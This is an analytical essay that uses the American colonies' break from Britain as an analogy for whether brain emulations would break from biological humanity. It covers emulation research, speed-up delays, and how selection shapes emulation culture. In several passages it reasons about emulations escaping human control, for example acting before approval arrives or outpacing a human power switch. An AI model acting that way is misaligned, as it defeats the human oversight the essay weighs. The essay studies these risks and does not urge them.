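# Settler colonies that broke from their mother countries as a comparison for brain emulations and humanity

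## What the comparison claims

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Writers on the long-run future have argued for years over how such software would behave. Some think it ought to be less dangerous than an artificial intelligence designed from scratch, because it would begin as a copy of a human mind, with a human's values.

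Settler colonies offer a way to test that reassurance. A settler colony is a community of emigrants who stay, reproduce the society they left and govern or displace the people already living there. The English who settled the east coast of North America in the seventeenth century took English law, language and religion with them, and their descendants fought a war to leave the British Empire. The colonists were an offshoot (a population that began as part of another and then lived apart from it), and they broke from the mother country, or metropole, even though they had started with its values. If biological humans can break from the society they came from, a shared origin is not enough to keep emulations loyal to the biological humans they came from.

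No one appears to have worked out this comparison at length. The economist Robin Hanson, who calls emulations "ems", comes close when he compares Earth people with space people, but no one has defended most of the steps from American colonists to emulations in print.

### What an emulation is, and how far the work has come

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs. An emulation also runs the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. An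 emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't. The safety argument needs an emulation in this strict sense, because a simulation reproduces a person's manner without reproducing what causes it.

Building an emulation requires recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring (a connectome), and a computer model that combines them. Mapping the wiring destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of late 2025, no team had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300. The largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue covered about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its neurons. A companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead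 of hardware and algorithms.

Most of the news in 2026 concerned fruit flies. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. They still describe modelling the human brain's 86 billion neurons as out of reach. Enthusiasts connected the fly map to video games, which led Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, to explain that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each connection or the electrical properties of the neurons, so modellers fill those gaps with guesses, published values and curve-fitting. The startup Eon had already claimed to have emulated a fly in a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain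 emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a 2024 paper, and Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that a full fly or zebrafish emulation is three to eight years away and a human one "a few decades" away. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), the philosophers Bradley and Saad allow that fine-grained human emulations may never be feasible.

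*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, reports that the best whole-animal model it found, of *C. elegans*, keeps the strengths of its connections fixed and so cannot learn. A mind that cannot learn cannot develop new interests, so the comparison applies only to emulations that can learn, which nobody yet knows how to make. The memo also estimates that running a single human emulation at ordinary human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips of the H100 class. The arithmetic relied on the language model Claude, so the figure is rough. Even so, the first emulations would probably be few and slow. Since colonies of a few people do not secede, the comparison is about a later, populous emulation society.

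### Why a human origin might make emulations safer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the basic argument in 2014, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024): emulations derive from humans, so they should have similar motivations and values. Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, argue that someone designing an AI has little room for error in specifying safe values, because the space of possible values is enormous and most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill us. With an emulation, nobody has to write human values down, because the scan carries them over. Salamon, who gave the talk, called emulations a "relatively known quantity". Daniel Eth went further in 2017, arguing that emulation is probably the best path to safe general AI, especially if the people scanned are unusually moral, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review*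 (2018).

In Bradley and Saad's fictional year 2080, some people hold a popular version of the argument from origins. They feel reassured because humanity has a mostly non-catastrophic record of aligning human brains with human values. Emma, the emulation in the story, shows how broad the term "human origin" can be. She starts as an average of thousands of brain scans and needs the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error before she thinks coherently. She is not a copy of anyone, so the argument is weaker for her than for an emulation of one known person.

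*NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that emulations need only be safer than the other routes to general AI. The colonial record can't refute that, because an emulation society that broke away as Virginia did might still be far safer for humanity than an AI with no human values. The record does cast doubt on the stronger belief that starting with human values is enough to make emulations safe.

Critics had already questioned that belief without referring to colonies. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* concedes that human values include aggression and the pursuit of power, and Salamon showed a picture of marching soldiers when she discussed emulations having our values. Emulations might also diverge from us because they were copied imperfectly, a cause that did not apply to colonists. Neuroscientists know little about the rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days. *Will whole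 brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would come to differ from its original much as a person does after long exposure to a drug, still recognisable but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality.

Other critics expect emulations to change even if the copy is perfect. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that an emulated person may be less moral than the original because the emulation's environment and abilities will be so different. Salamon and Shulman add that whoever runs emulations could test variations of a mind and copy the one that worked best, and that competition could then erode human values. The colonies are useful evidence here because they also put people with familiar values in a new environment.

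### The argument in steps

Put together, the comparison runs like this:

1. The American colonists began with the values of the mother country.
2. They broke from it. (A break is an offshoot's rejection of its parent's authority, whether by war or by agreement.)
3. Certain conditions drove the break. The usual candidates are distance, a culture that had drifted, rapid growth, conflicting economic interests, practice in self-government, and taxes from a parliament in which the colonists had no seats.
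4. An emulation society would meet those conditions, or enough of them.
5. So an emulation society would probably break from biological humans too, even if it began with human values.

The first two steps are history, and they are enough to show that a shared origin does not guarantee loyalty, because that takes only one counterexample. The prediction in step 5 needs much more support. Step 3 is a causal claim about a single revolution, and people have disputed the causes since before the war began (Edmund Burke gave Parliament his own list in March 1775). Step 4 is a forecast about a society that does not exist, and none of the writers above makes it in these terms.

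An argument from analogy works only if the same causes operate in both cases, and surface likeness is a poor guide to whether they do. The Atlantic mattered politically because orders and answers took weeks to cross it. Emulations would have no ocean to cross, but they could face a similar delay if they ran much faster than people. Salamon and Shulman imagine emulations that run a hundred or a thousand times faster (this multiple is the speed-up). At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation that puts a question to a biological human and gets the answer a day later has waited nearly three years of subjective time, which is time as the emulation experiences it. An emulation that only just reaches human speed would wait one day, so this cause would not apply to it.

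The analogy is weaker because colonists could get food and timber from their land without London's approval, while emulations would live on hardware that biological humans might own, power and switch off. Colonial history would have been different if Britain had held that kind of power over the colonists. Anyone who applies a cause of the American Revolution to emulations therefore has to ask whether it depended on the colonists' physical independence.

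One revolution also can't show which of its conditions mattered. Nova Scotia, like the colonies that rebelled, was far from London and had an elected assembly, but it stayed in the empire, so those two conditions together can't have been sufficient.

### The American case in dates

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1607 | The Virginia Company founds Jamestown, the first lasting English settlement in North America. |
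| 1763 | The Treaty of Paris ends the Seven Years' War. France gives up Canada, and Britain comes out with a large debt and an American garrison to pay for. |
| 1765 | Parliament passes the Stamp Act, a tax on legal papers, newspapers and other printed matter in the colonies. After riots and boycotts it repeals the tax in 1766, but asserts its right to make laws for the colonies "in all cases whatsoever". |
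| 1773 | Protesters in Boston throw the East India Company's tea into the harbour. |
| 1774 | Parliament answers with the Coercive Acts, which close the port of Boston and cut back self-government in Massachusetts. Twelve colonies send delegates to a Continental Congress. |
| 1775 | Fighting begins at Lexington and Concord in April. |
| 1776 | Congress declares independence in July. |
| 1783 | Britain recognises the independence of the United States. |

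The American colonies broke away quickly after a long period under British rule. For 156 years after Jamestown they often quarrelled with London but never left, and in 1763 most colonists celebrated a British victory as their own. Congress was still petitioning the king for reconciliation in July 1775, after the war had begun, but it declared independence in July 1776. An observer in 1763 who judged the colonies' loyalty by their record would have been badly wrong, despite having over a century of evidence.

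The same would apply to a long period of good behaviour by emulations, which might not look long from outside. At a speed-up of 1,000, the 169 years from Jamestown to the Declaration would take about 62 calendar days, and the thirteen years of crisis less than five days. This conversion does not show that politics among emulations would keep the same pace in subjective time, and anything that depended on factories, power stations or biological humans would still happen at the old speed.

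### What "divergence" can mean

People who worry that emulations will "diverge" from humanity may mean different values, political separation or violent conflict. These often occur together, as they partly did in America, but each can occur without the others.

A colony can hold different values from its mother country for a long time without separating. The Puritans who settled Massachusetts in the 1630s had left England because they objected to the religious policy of Charles I, but their colony stayed under the Crown for more than 140 years. Separation doesn't require new values, either. The American revolutionaries said, at least until independence, that they were defending the rights of Englishmen, and much of their quarrel with Parliament was over who had the right to apply principles that both sides professed. Colonies can also separate without a war, as Canada, Australia and New Zealand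 did by stages and by agreement. And violence doesn't always lead to separation. Armed rebels rose in Upper and Lower Canada in 1837 but lost, and both provinces remained British.

The argument from human origins is about values. Suppose it succeeds completely, and every emulation keeps the values of the person it came from. Those values would include much self-interest and, in most people, a dislike of being governed by strangers who don't understand their circumstances. An emulation could want the same things as its original and still want its own government, because the original would want one too in the same position.

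The outcomes also differ greatly in how much they would harm biological humans. Emulations with strange tastes and customs might be no worse than foreigners with strange tastes and customs. Biological humans would lose some control and perhaps some income in a negotiated separation, but they could lose everything in a war against a larger and faster population. Evidence that emulations would drift in culture, or would want to govern themselves, does not by itself show that they would fight such a war.

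## Distance and the delay between order and answer

On 22 March 1775, four weeks before the fighting began, the member of Parliament Edmund Burke tried to persuade the House of Commons to make peace with the colonies. In *Burke's Speech on Conciliation with America*, he traced American resistance to six causes. The colonists descended from Englishmen who had emigrated when England's love of liberty was at its height, and they kept the English habit of defending liberty by fighting over taxes. Their elected assemblies made them proud of their share in government. Most people in the northern colonies belonged to Protestant churches that had grown up in opposition to the state. Slaveholders in the South valued freedom as a kind of rank because they lived among enslaved people. Americans also studied law, and Burke had heard that Blackstone's *Commentaries* sold nearly as well there as in England.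 The sixth cause was the three thousand miles of ocean between the colonists and London.

Burke thought the Americans resisted partly because they were so English, which counts against expecting a human origin to keep emulations loyal. He was arguing for a policy, so his list of six causes is better evidence of what a well-informed contemporary believed than of what moved the colonists. But remoteness, unlike the other five, doesn't depend on anyone's character, and it would weaken a government even if its subjects were content.

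### What the ocean did to British government

Selesky's *Communication Time* reports that a ship normally took one month to sail from North America to England and two months to return. A letter from Boston and its answer therefore took about three months, if London replied at once. Fast ships could carry news sooner. On 31 March 1774 the king assented to the bill closing Boston's port, and the news reached Boston on 10 May. Letters to some colonies took much longer. Dickerson's *American Colonial Government 1696-1765* notes that Britain ran no regular mail to America until 1755, so letters travelled on merchant ships, and few ocean-going ships called at Connecticut or North Carolina. In the late 1750s, a letter to the governor of North Carolina from the Board of Trade, the London body supervising the colonies, took more than six months to arrive, from 10 March to 15 September.

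Burke argued that this delay weakened London's control, because the lack of a quick explanation of a single point could defeat a whole system. London based its orders on reports that were already weeks old. By the time an order arrived, the situation had often changed, or the official who received it found one point unclear. He could then wait three months for an answer or use his own judgement, and London's control weakened as he relied more on his own judgement.

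Burke concluded that every large empire rules its edges loosely because it has no alternative. The Ottoman Sultan, he said, "governs with a loose rein, that he may govern at all". Before 1763, Britain had likewise enforced its rules in America only lightly. Burke called this "salutary neglect" and believed the colonies had flourished because of it. He granted that the navy could punish people across any sea, but argued that Britain did not govern a people it had to keep reconquering.

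In May 1781, during the Revolutionary War, the minister responsible for the colonies, George Germain, sent instructions from London that forced the British commander in New York, Henry Clinton, to cancel orders he had already given to Cornwallis in Virginia. Selesky says a commander in America could receive London's counter-orders before the orders they replaced. Delay could also favour the side that handled it better. General Gage put his report on the fighting at Lexington and Concord aboard a ship on 22 April 1775. The Massachusetts leaders sent their version four days later, in a ship without cargo, and it reached London twelve days before his.

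By then colonists were complaining about the delay itself. Jefferson, in *A Summary View of the Rights of British America* (1774), protested that the king let colonial laws lie in England for years without approving or rejecting them. The king had also told his governors to pass no important law without a clause suspending it until he approved. Such a law had to cross the Atlantic twice before it took effect, by which time, Jefferson said, the harm it was meant to remedy might have run its course. Thomas Paine used the delay to argue for independence in *Common Sense* (1776), describing the folly of waiting four or five months for an answer and then needing "five or six more to explain it in".

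Paine was writing propaganda, but the delays of years that Jefferson described, and even the months that Paine described, were longer than ships needed. Much of the wait would have remained even with faster ships, because the government had other business and gave the colonies little attention.

### Speed in place of an ocean

For an emulation, even one in the same building as the biological humans who supervised it, the delay would come from its speed-up:

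subjective delay = calendar delay × speed-up

At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation experiences a one-hour wait for an answer as about six weeks, and a five-second spoken sentence as nearly an hour and a half. The last column of the table shows how long a human reply would have to take to feel, to the emulation, like a three-month Atlantic round trip.

| Speed-up | Subjective wait for a one-hour reply | Subjective wait for a one-day reply | Reply time equivalent to the Atlantic |
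|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 9 days |
| 100 | 4 days | 100 days | 22 hours |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 2.7 years | 2 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 2,700 years | 8 seconds |

The comparison with the colonies doesn't need extreme speeds. For an emulation running only 100 times as fast as a human, waiting until the next day for a supervisor's answer would feel about as long as colonists in Boston waited for an answer from London.

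Human institutions are slower than individual humans, so emulations would wait even longer for their answers. Six days passed between the Commons' vote on the Boston Port Bill and the king's assent, which Parliament would have considered quick. Emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans would experience those six days as sixteen years. At that speed, a quarrel like the one that ran for eleven years from the Stamp Act to independence would take four calendar days, and could begin and end between two weekly meetings of a human committee.

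London and Boston waited equally long for each other's answers, but a delay caused by a difference in thinking speed would be unequal. Biological humans would hardly wait for emulations at all, because an answer that took an emulation a week of thought would arrive in ten minutes. Humans would instead have difficulty keeping up. A supervisor who read a report every morning would face nearly three years of events each time, and any instruction based on the report would be out of date before the supervisor had finished typing it.

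Suppose biological humans required emulations to get approval before doing anything important. This rule would closely resemble the suspending clause that Jefferson complained about, even though it sounds like a modest safeguard. If approval took a week, an emulation at a speed-up of 1,000 would experience a nineteen-year wait, which an ordinary person would find intolerable too. Even emulations that wanted to obey would have a practical reason to act first and report later, as colonial officials often did.

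Biological humans who held the power switch might stop an emulation society within seconds of deciding to, but they would have to notice a problem first. If noticing and acting took ten minutes, the emulations would have lived through a week. An automatic cut-off could react much faster, but someone would have to specify its triggers in advance. Switching emulations off can also stop disobedience without helping anyone govern from day to day, which is the defect Burke saw in using the navy.

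### Whether fast minds would lose touch with one another

Jacob Cannell argued in 2011 that societies of very fast minds would break into separate cultures. He compared the time a message takes to arrive with the time a basic step of thought takes, which is about a millisecond for a human neuron. When long-distance messages took months, this ratio was more than a billion. People invented ideas locally much faster than they could spread them, so dialects became languages and cultures divided. A signal now crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, which lowers the ratio to the hundreds, and Cannell thinks cultures have begun to converge. Speeding up thought a million times would raise the ratio to about a hundred million, which he likens to the Roman Empire or America before the Civil War. A speed-up of a billion would raise it to about a hundred billion, and he expects that global governments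 and markets would then be unlikely or impossible.

Cannell's Roman comparison doesn't fit his own numbers. A hundred million milliseconds is a little over a day, and he puts the subjective wait for a distant website at a day or two. Ordinary post from Boston to New York took six to nine days in the 1770s, yet the two towns rebelled together. Emulations on opposite sides of the planet, at a speed-up of a million, would hear from each other sooner than that. His conclusion is more plausible at a speed-up of a billion, where a signal across the world takes subjective years.

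His ratio is more informative when applied to an emulation and a biological human, a pair that was not his main concern. At a speed-up of 1,000, an hour's wait for a human reply is 3.6 billion steps of thought, well inside the range where he expects cultures to separate. Two emulations at that speed would experience a wait of only three to five minutes for a signal from the far side of the world, so they could communicate much faster with each other than with us. This would make it much easier for them to organise than it was for the American colonists, who managed to organise a Congress even though a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia took almost a month, about as long as a ship from Boston to England.

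Readers who replied to Cannell doubted that fast minds would be as impatient as he assumed. A mind that expected to live a very long time might plan far ahead, whatever its speed. It could also wait, or sleep through the delay, and an uploaded person might not want to run at full speed all the time. Another reader complained that Cannell had not separated how long a message takes from how much it can carry. In the colonies, a ship too slow for a quick decision could still bring a whole library, and Americans went on reading English law while London's orders arrived too late. Slow messages may do more harm to government than to a shared culture, though cultures can drift apart for other reasons.

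Keith Henson made a similar forecast, in which emulations run a million times faster than people and live in undersea clusters about 300 metres in radius. He chose that radius so nobody would wait more than two subjective seconds for a reply, and he thought each cluster would have its own culture. In Overcoming Bias' *Henson On Ems*, Robin Hanson objects that people kept integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and that we have many cultures today although we can all talk almost instantly. He adds that the size of cities has tracked how far people can commute in an hour, not how far apart they can converse. He also doubts that many emulations could afford such speeds, because running a million times faster should cost about a million times more.

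Hanson does expect emulations to group themselves by speed. In a separate post on Overcoming Bias, he reasons that emulations who often talk to each other would find it easier to run at the same speed, so speeds would cluster around a few standards. Emulations who often talk to biological humans would run near human speed. Distance would also limit speed, because the delay over the same cable seems longer to a faster emulation. Emulations who wanted to run fast and still converse easily would have to live close together, and a firm or city that spread out would have a reason to slow down. Under Henson's two-second rule, a community running at 1,000 times human speed could have a radius of 300 kilometres, so this limit is loose for moderately fast emulations.

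Hanson forecasts that the fastest emulations will be the leaders, because a faster mind has an edge in negotiation and one very fast manager can do work that would otherwise need many managers to coordinate. Biological humans would then seem slowest to the emulations who set policy, and we would mostly meet their slower, less powerful colleagues. Hanson adds that slow emulations have more trouble reading fast ones than fast ones have reading them. He doesn't apply this to biological humans, but the imbalance would presumably be worse for us.

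Emulations would also run at hugely different speeds from one another. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) explains Hanson's estimate for the slowest. Halving an emulation's speed roughly halves its computing cost but doesn't change the cost of storing its memories, so slowing down further saves little once storage is the main expense. Hanson's middle estimate for that point is a ten-billionth of human speed. Some emulations would live whole lives while others began a single thought, whereas people in Britain and its colonies lived at the same rate. If emulations broke away from humanity, the fast ones might leave slow emulations behind as well as humans.

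### The Atlantic after steam and the telegraph

Delay can't explain the timing of the American break, because the colonies rebelled when they were easier to reach than they had been for most of their history. A summary of Steele's *The English Atlantic* describes more shipping, new postal services and newspapers between 1675 and 1740, along with growing political, economic and social integration. Regular mail followed in 1755. Delay does explain why Britain had governed loosely and why ministers found closer government so hard to carry out when they tried it after 1763.

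The nineteenth century better supports the idea that faster contact binds an offshoot to its parent. *Reconfiguring empire* describes how, from about 1850, the steamship, railway and telegraph let Britain and its settler societies deal with each other in ways unimaginable fifty years earlier. The historian James Belich argues in *Replenishing the Earth* that the settlers' links with London (and, for the American West, with New York) tightened in this period, a process he calls "re-colonization". According to The Independent's review, settlers expected their booming economies to make them great and independent powers, but the booms collapsed and exports to the old country rescued them. Canada, Australia and New Zealand then grew closer to Britain in trade and identity well into the twentieth century.

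It is hard to say how much of this was due to speed. Belich's account depends on the settlers' need for customers. Steamships mattered because they carried meat and grain cheaply as well as letters quickly, and a telegraph line to a colony with nothing to sell might have changed little. *Dissolving Distance* (Bell 2005) traces the argument about distance from the American crisis onwards, and Bell's book *The Idea of Greater Britain* describes Victorian enthusiasts who believed that the telegraph and the steamship had shrunk time and space enough to bring Britain and its settlers into closer union. They founded the Imperial Federation League in 1884, but it failed, and the settler colonies eventually became independent despite the telegraph. Quick communication seems to have made the connection friendlier and longer-lasting, but not permanent.

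Better technology shortened the wait for messages between London and Sydney without slowing life in either city. Emulations would reverse this trend, because as better hardware let them run faster, they would experience a longer wait for each answer from biological humans.

### Slowing down and using go-betweens

An emulation could close the gap by slowing to human speed for a conversation, which would then feel normal to both sides. Hanson describes the reverse for two emulations, where the slow one moves briefly to faster hardware. Biological humans can't do that, so the emulation would have to adjust. If the conversation lasted an hour and the emulation's colleagues ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would live six weeks without it, and its information would be as stale as that of a colonial agent who had just landed from London. An emulation that slept while a biological human thought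 would skip the wait but fall behind its colleagues in the same way.

That disadvantage would vanish if all emulations slowed down together. If hardware cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, ten emulations at a speed-up of 100 cost about as much as one at 1,000 and do the same number of hours of thinking, so a general speed limit might sacrifice less work than it seems to. The loss would fall on work that can't be divided among several minds and on anyone in a race, the same cases in which Hanson expects people to pay for speed. Each firm or country would gain by exceeding the limit while its rivals kept to it, so someone would have to inspect the hardware. Still, a speed limit would shorten the delay as emulations experience it, whereas British ministers had no power to reduce the distance to the colonies.

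Another possibility is a go-between that runs at an intermediate speed, such as a speed-up of 30 between a biological human and an emulation at 1,000. When the human takes an hour to reply, the go-between waits thirty subjective hours, which is tedious but bearable. When the go-between spends an hour of its own time on a question, the fast emulation waits about a day and a half, far less than the six weeks it would wait for the human. But if the go-between has to ask the human, the fast emulation waits the full six weeks plus the go-between's thinking time.

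Royal governors in America were in much the same position. They lived close enough to the colonists to decide things quickly, but London tried to control them with written instructions, including the ones on suspending clauses that angered Jefferson. Strict instructions brought back the delay that a governor on the spot should have removed. Looser ones would have allowed quicker decisions but left the governor to decide what the Crown wanted. An emulation go-between would need the same freedom to be useful, and it would live a month among emulations for every day lived by the biological humans it represented.

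## How an offshoot's culture comes to differ from its parent's

Some royal governors married into colonial families, bought land in the colonies, and in time came to see things much as the colonists did. A whole offshoot can change in the same way. Its members may differ from the start from the people who stayed behind, because emigrants are not a random sample. Their new surroundings may then reward habits that the old country did not, and eventually they may begin to call themselves a separate people. There is some evidence for each step, though historians disagree about whether the American colonists were growing less British before they rebelled.

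### Who leaves

In *The Founding of New Societies*, the political scientist Hartz (1964) argued that a colony carries only a fragment of its parent society. He compared the United States, Latin America, South Africa, Canada and Australia, and thought each had kept the ideology dominant at home when settlers founded the colony.

Hartz saw European politics as a long argument among defenders of aristocracy, middle-class liberals and, later, socialists, who each developed their ideas by fighting the others. The English who went to America came mostly from the middle of society, and they left behind the nobility and most of the argument. Liberal ideas about property and individual rights came to look like common sense because hardly anyone opposed them, and a socialist movement had no aristocratic order to react against. French Canadians similarly kept much of the outlook of France before its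 revolution of 1789, long after France had changed. On this theory, colonists can diverge from the parent society without changing at all, because the parent society changes.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Forging a Distinct American Identity* also mentions the lack of a titled nobility and of rigid class lines marked by accent and dress. But a single label poorly describes colonies that included both Puritan farmers and Virginian slaveholders. About a fifth of the people in the rebelling colonies were Africans or their descendants, nearly all of them enslaved, who had not brought any English ideology across the Atlantic.

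Hartz compared whole societies, so he couldn't show whether the people who left had differed from their neighbours. In *Those Who Stayed*, the economist Knudsen (2019) used records from Denmark, Norway and Sweden to test whether individualists were more likely to emigrate between 1850 and 1920, when about a quarter of the population left. Someone who relies less on family and neighbours for support and identity should find it easier to leave them.

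No one surveyed nineteenth-century Scandinavians about their values, so Knudsen estimated them from first names. She reasoned that parents who choose a very common name want their child to fit in, and that the child picks up some of the same outlook at home. She measured how common a name was by the share of children of the same sex, district and decade of birth who had it. She then traced 936,125 boys from early censuses either to the passenger list of an emigrant ship or to a later census at home.

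Boys with common names emigrated less, even after adjusting for birth order, the father's work, the family's property and much else. A rise of one standard deviation in the commonness of a name went with a fall of about 0.07 standard deviations in emigration. Only 5.4 percent of boys in the sample emigrated, so this implies a fall of about 1.6 percentage points, nearly a third of the emigration rate. Boys who lived with a grandparent, or in the district where a parent was born, also emigrated less often.

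Names are an indirect measure, and men with unusual names are easier to find in old records, which could bias the results. Knudsen guarded against this by tracing emigrants and stayers with the same method. She also got similar results from whole groups of people who shared a name. These groups included women, whom she couldn't trace individually because they changed surname when they married.

Emigrants were less strongly selected for individualism in decades when many people left a district, when many earlier emigrants had already gone, and when unusual cold hurt farming. Puritans often went to Massachusetts in the 1630s as families and congregations and took their social ties with them, so Knudsen's reasoning predicts that they were less individualistic than emigrants who travelled alone, although they were certainly unusual in religion. The Scandinavian emigrants she studied joined countries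 that already existed, so her results are evidence about how emigrants differ from people who stay, but not about whether emigrants rebel.

Knudsen also found that in parts of Scandinavia that lost more individualists to emigration, common names were more popular in both 1910 and 2015, and people gave more collectivist answers in modern surveys. She calls this evidence more descriptive than the rest. If it holds up, emigration widened the cultural gap by making Scandinavia more collectivist as well as making the settlers' new societies more individualist.

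### Whom people would scan first

Brain scanning would probably be much more selective than emigration. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. That is about one in eight million people alive today, and he compares them to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He also expects them to be smarter, more religious, more conscientious, more agreeable, less neurotic and more often married than people are now, because he thinks people with these traits get more done. He expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be younger and still able to learn easily.

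Hartz's middle-class settlers were much more varied than a population of emulations made by copying 1,000 people many times. One person's odd opinion hardly matters among millions of settlers, but if one of those 1,000 people had an odd opinion, millions of emulations could share it.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, would choose whom to upload more for character than for output. They compare this to choosing what sort of god we would like to have. They want volunteers aged 21 to 65, and a training period to get to know each candidate and let doubters withdraw. The project's staff and their relatives could not apply. The ideal candidate would be a competent researcher who dislikes conflict, values close relationships, and cares more about other people's welfare than about power. They also want someone who scores high on achievement, stimulation and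 self-direction and is less attached to tradition, partly because psychologists have linked those values to life satisfaction.

Self-direction and a weak attachment to tradition sound a lot like the traits that made Knudsen's Scandinavians more willing to leave. A committee that followed this advice might therefore choose people who would also find it relatively easy to leave biological humanity. Their dislike of conflict would make them less inclined to leave, or at least make a negotiated separation more likely than a war. In any case, the committee would only be choosing a starting point, since Feygin and her co-authors assume that an emulation's own experiences would keep shaping it.

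Volunteers would also have to accept the destruction of their brains. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. People who believe scanning would kill them would mostly not volunteer. So the first emulations would tend to believe they are the people who were scanned, and many biological humans would disagree.

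If Knudsen is right about social ties, early volunteers would also tend to have weak ones, and this selection would lessen once most people had friends who were already emulations. She also found that emigration changed the outlook of those who stayed, but Scandinavia lost a quarter of its people. Losing 1,000 people out of eight billion would barely change the outlook of biological humanity.

### What the new setting rewards

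In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that life on the edge of settlement had made Americans individualists. Psychologists later suggested that people who were already independent had chosen to move there. Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse (2020), in *Frontier Culture*, found evidence that both contributed. They traced the moving frontier from 1790 to 1890 and calculated how long each county had spent on it, which they call "total frontier experience". Like Knudsen, they used uncommon children's names as a sign of individualism, and found more of them in frontier counties. Counties with more frontier experience remained more individualistic, and more opposed to government redistribution, long after the frontier closed.

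The study annoyed many historians. Broadstreet's *On the Frontier Thesis* describes the reaction on Twitter and also calls Turner's thesis outdated. Turner wrote as if settlers were moving into empty land, when they were taking it from the people who lived there. That is a serious fault in a history of the West, but it doesn't by itself refute a statistical link between time on the frontier and individualism.

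The study is at best indirect evidence about the break with Britain, because its data start fourteen years after the Declaration of Independence. The later history of the frontier also suggests that cultural difference alone is not enough to cause a break. Western settlers became more individualistic than people in the East but stayed in the United States, where their territories could become states on equal terms with the old ones. The South did secede in 1860 and 1861, but over slavery, and the pattern that Bazzi and his co-authors found does not follow the divide between North and South.

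For emulations, the new setting would mostly be work. Hanson expects them to earn little more than the cost of the hardware they run on and to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. He thinks they would value honour, order, hierarchy, religion and industry more than people in rich countries do now, and leisure, sharing and variety less. This is closer to the culture of a farming village than to frontier individualism. Because their managers and leaders would also be emulations, habits of obedience, loyalty and hard work would attach emulations to their own society and make it more formidable in any conflict with biological humans.

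Colonial culture changed as children learned from their parents and neighbours. An emulation society's culture could change without any learning if firms copied some people more than others. Suppose firms scan a woman devoted to her work and a man fond of long holidays, and start with the same number of copies of each. If each round of hiring raises the ratio of her copies to his by five percent, her copies outnumber his by about 130 to 1 after 100 rounds. Almost all the emulations are then devoted to their work, although none of them has changed its values.

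Testing variations of one mind and copying the best, the danger that Salamon and Shulman raised, would be faster. In Shulman's own paper, a group trains thousands or millions of copies by different methods, or alters the software to imitate drugs or surgery, then deletes all but the best performers. Most alterations would do damage, but a few might raise output. If wages are near subsistence, a lineage with a modest advantage could outbid the others for computing hardware, so rivals would have to adopt even changes that risk insanity or altered values.

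Hanson is less alarmed, because he thinks brains are too complicated to redesign. He expects emulations to keep all the major human capacities but perhaps lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting. The disagreement depends largely on how far someone can alter an emulation before it stops working, which nobody can measure until one exists. Selection among unaltered people, as in the example of the two workers, would still occur even if Hanson is right about brains.

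### When colonists began to call themselves American

People can differ from their parent society for generations without thinking of themselves as a separate people. It is hard to tell when the American colonists began to see themselves as one, because there were no opinion polls and the letters of leaders such as Thomas Jefferson and Samuel Adams are poor evidence of what their followers thought. The political scientist Richard Merritt therefore studied newspapers, which came out every week and reached more of the public.

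According to Cecconi (2021), Merritt's 1965 study counted place names and similar terms in a selection of colonial papers from 1735 to 1775. Cecconi uses words for places in her own work on the period because she thinks a national identity always involves a territory. American Foreign Relations' *Nationalism Constructing an american identity* reports that Merritt found 1770 was the year when leading papers referred to "America" more often than to "British colonies". Other scholars prefer earlier dates. Boyd Shafer saw the beginnings of a national loyalty by 1740, and Paul Varg chose 1759, when Britain was winning its war with France.

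A count of names is weak evidence of loyalty, since a writer could say "America" as a loyal Englishman might say "Yorkshire", without wanting independence. But Merritt's date comes five years after the Stamp Act, which taxed all the colonies together and so gave printers a new reason to write about them together. The common name may have spread because of the quarrel with Britain, rather than started it. If the earlier dates are right, a sense of being American could have come first, though 1759 fits this poorly because colonists were then celebrating British victories.

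Emulations might be slower than colonists to think of themselves as one people. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects emulations to trust their clans more than we trust our families. Clans with many copies would discriminate against clans with few. He also expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly, and most emulations to identify mainly with a job and a team. Society would divide further by speed, region and whether people remembered the human era. With so many other loyalties, emulations might care little about being emulations.

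Emulations' memories of human life would also slow their cultural divergence. By 1776 most white colonists had been born in America and had never seen England, so their attachment to it had to pass through several generations. An emulation of someone scanned at forty would remember forty years of human life, including human parents and a human childhood, and so would a fresh copy made from the same scan a century later.

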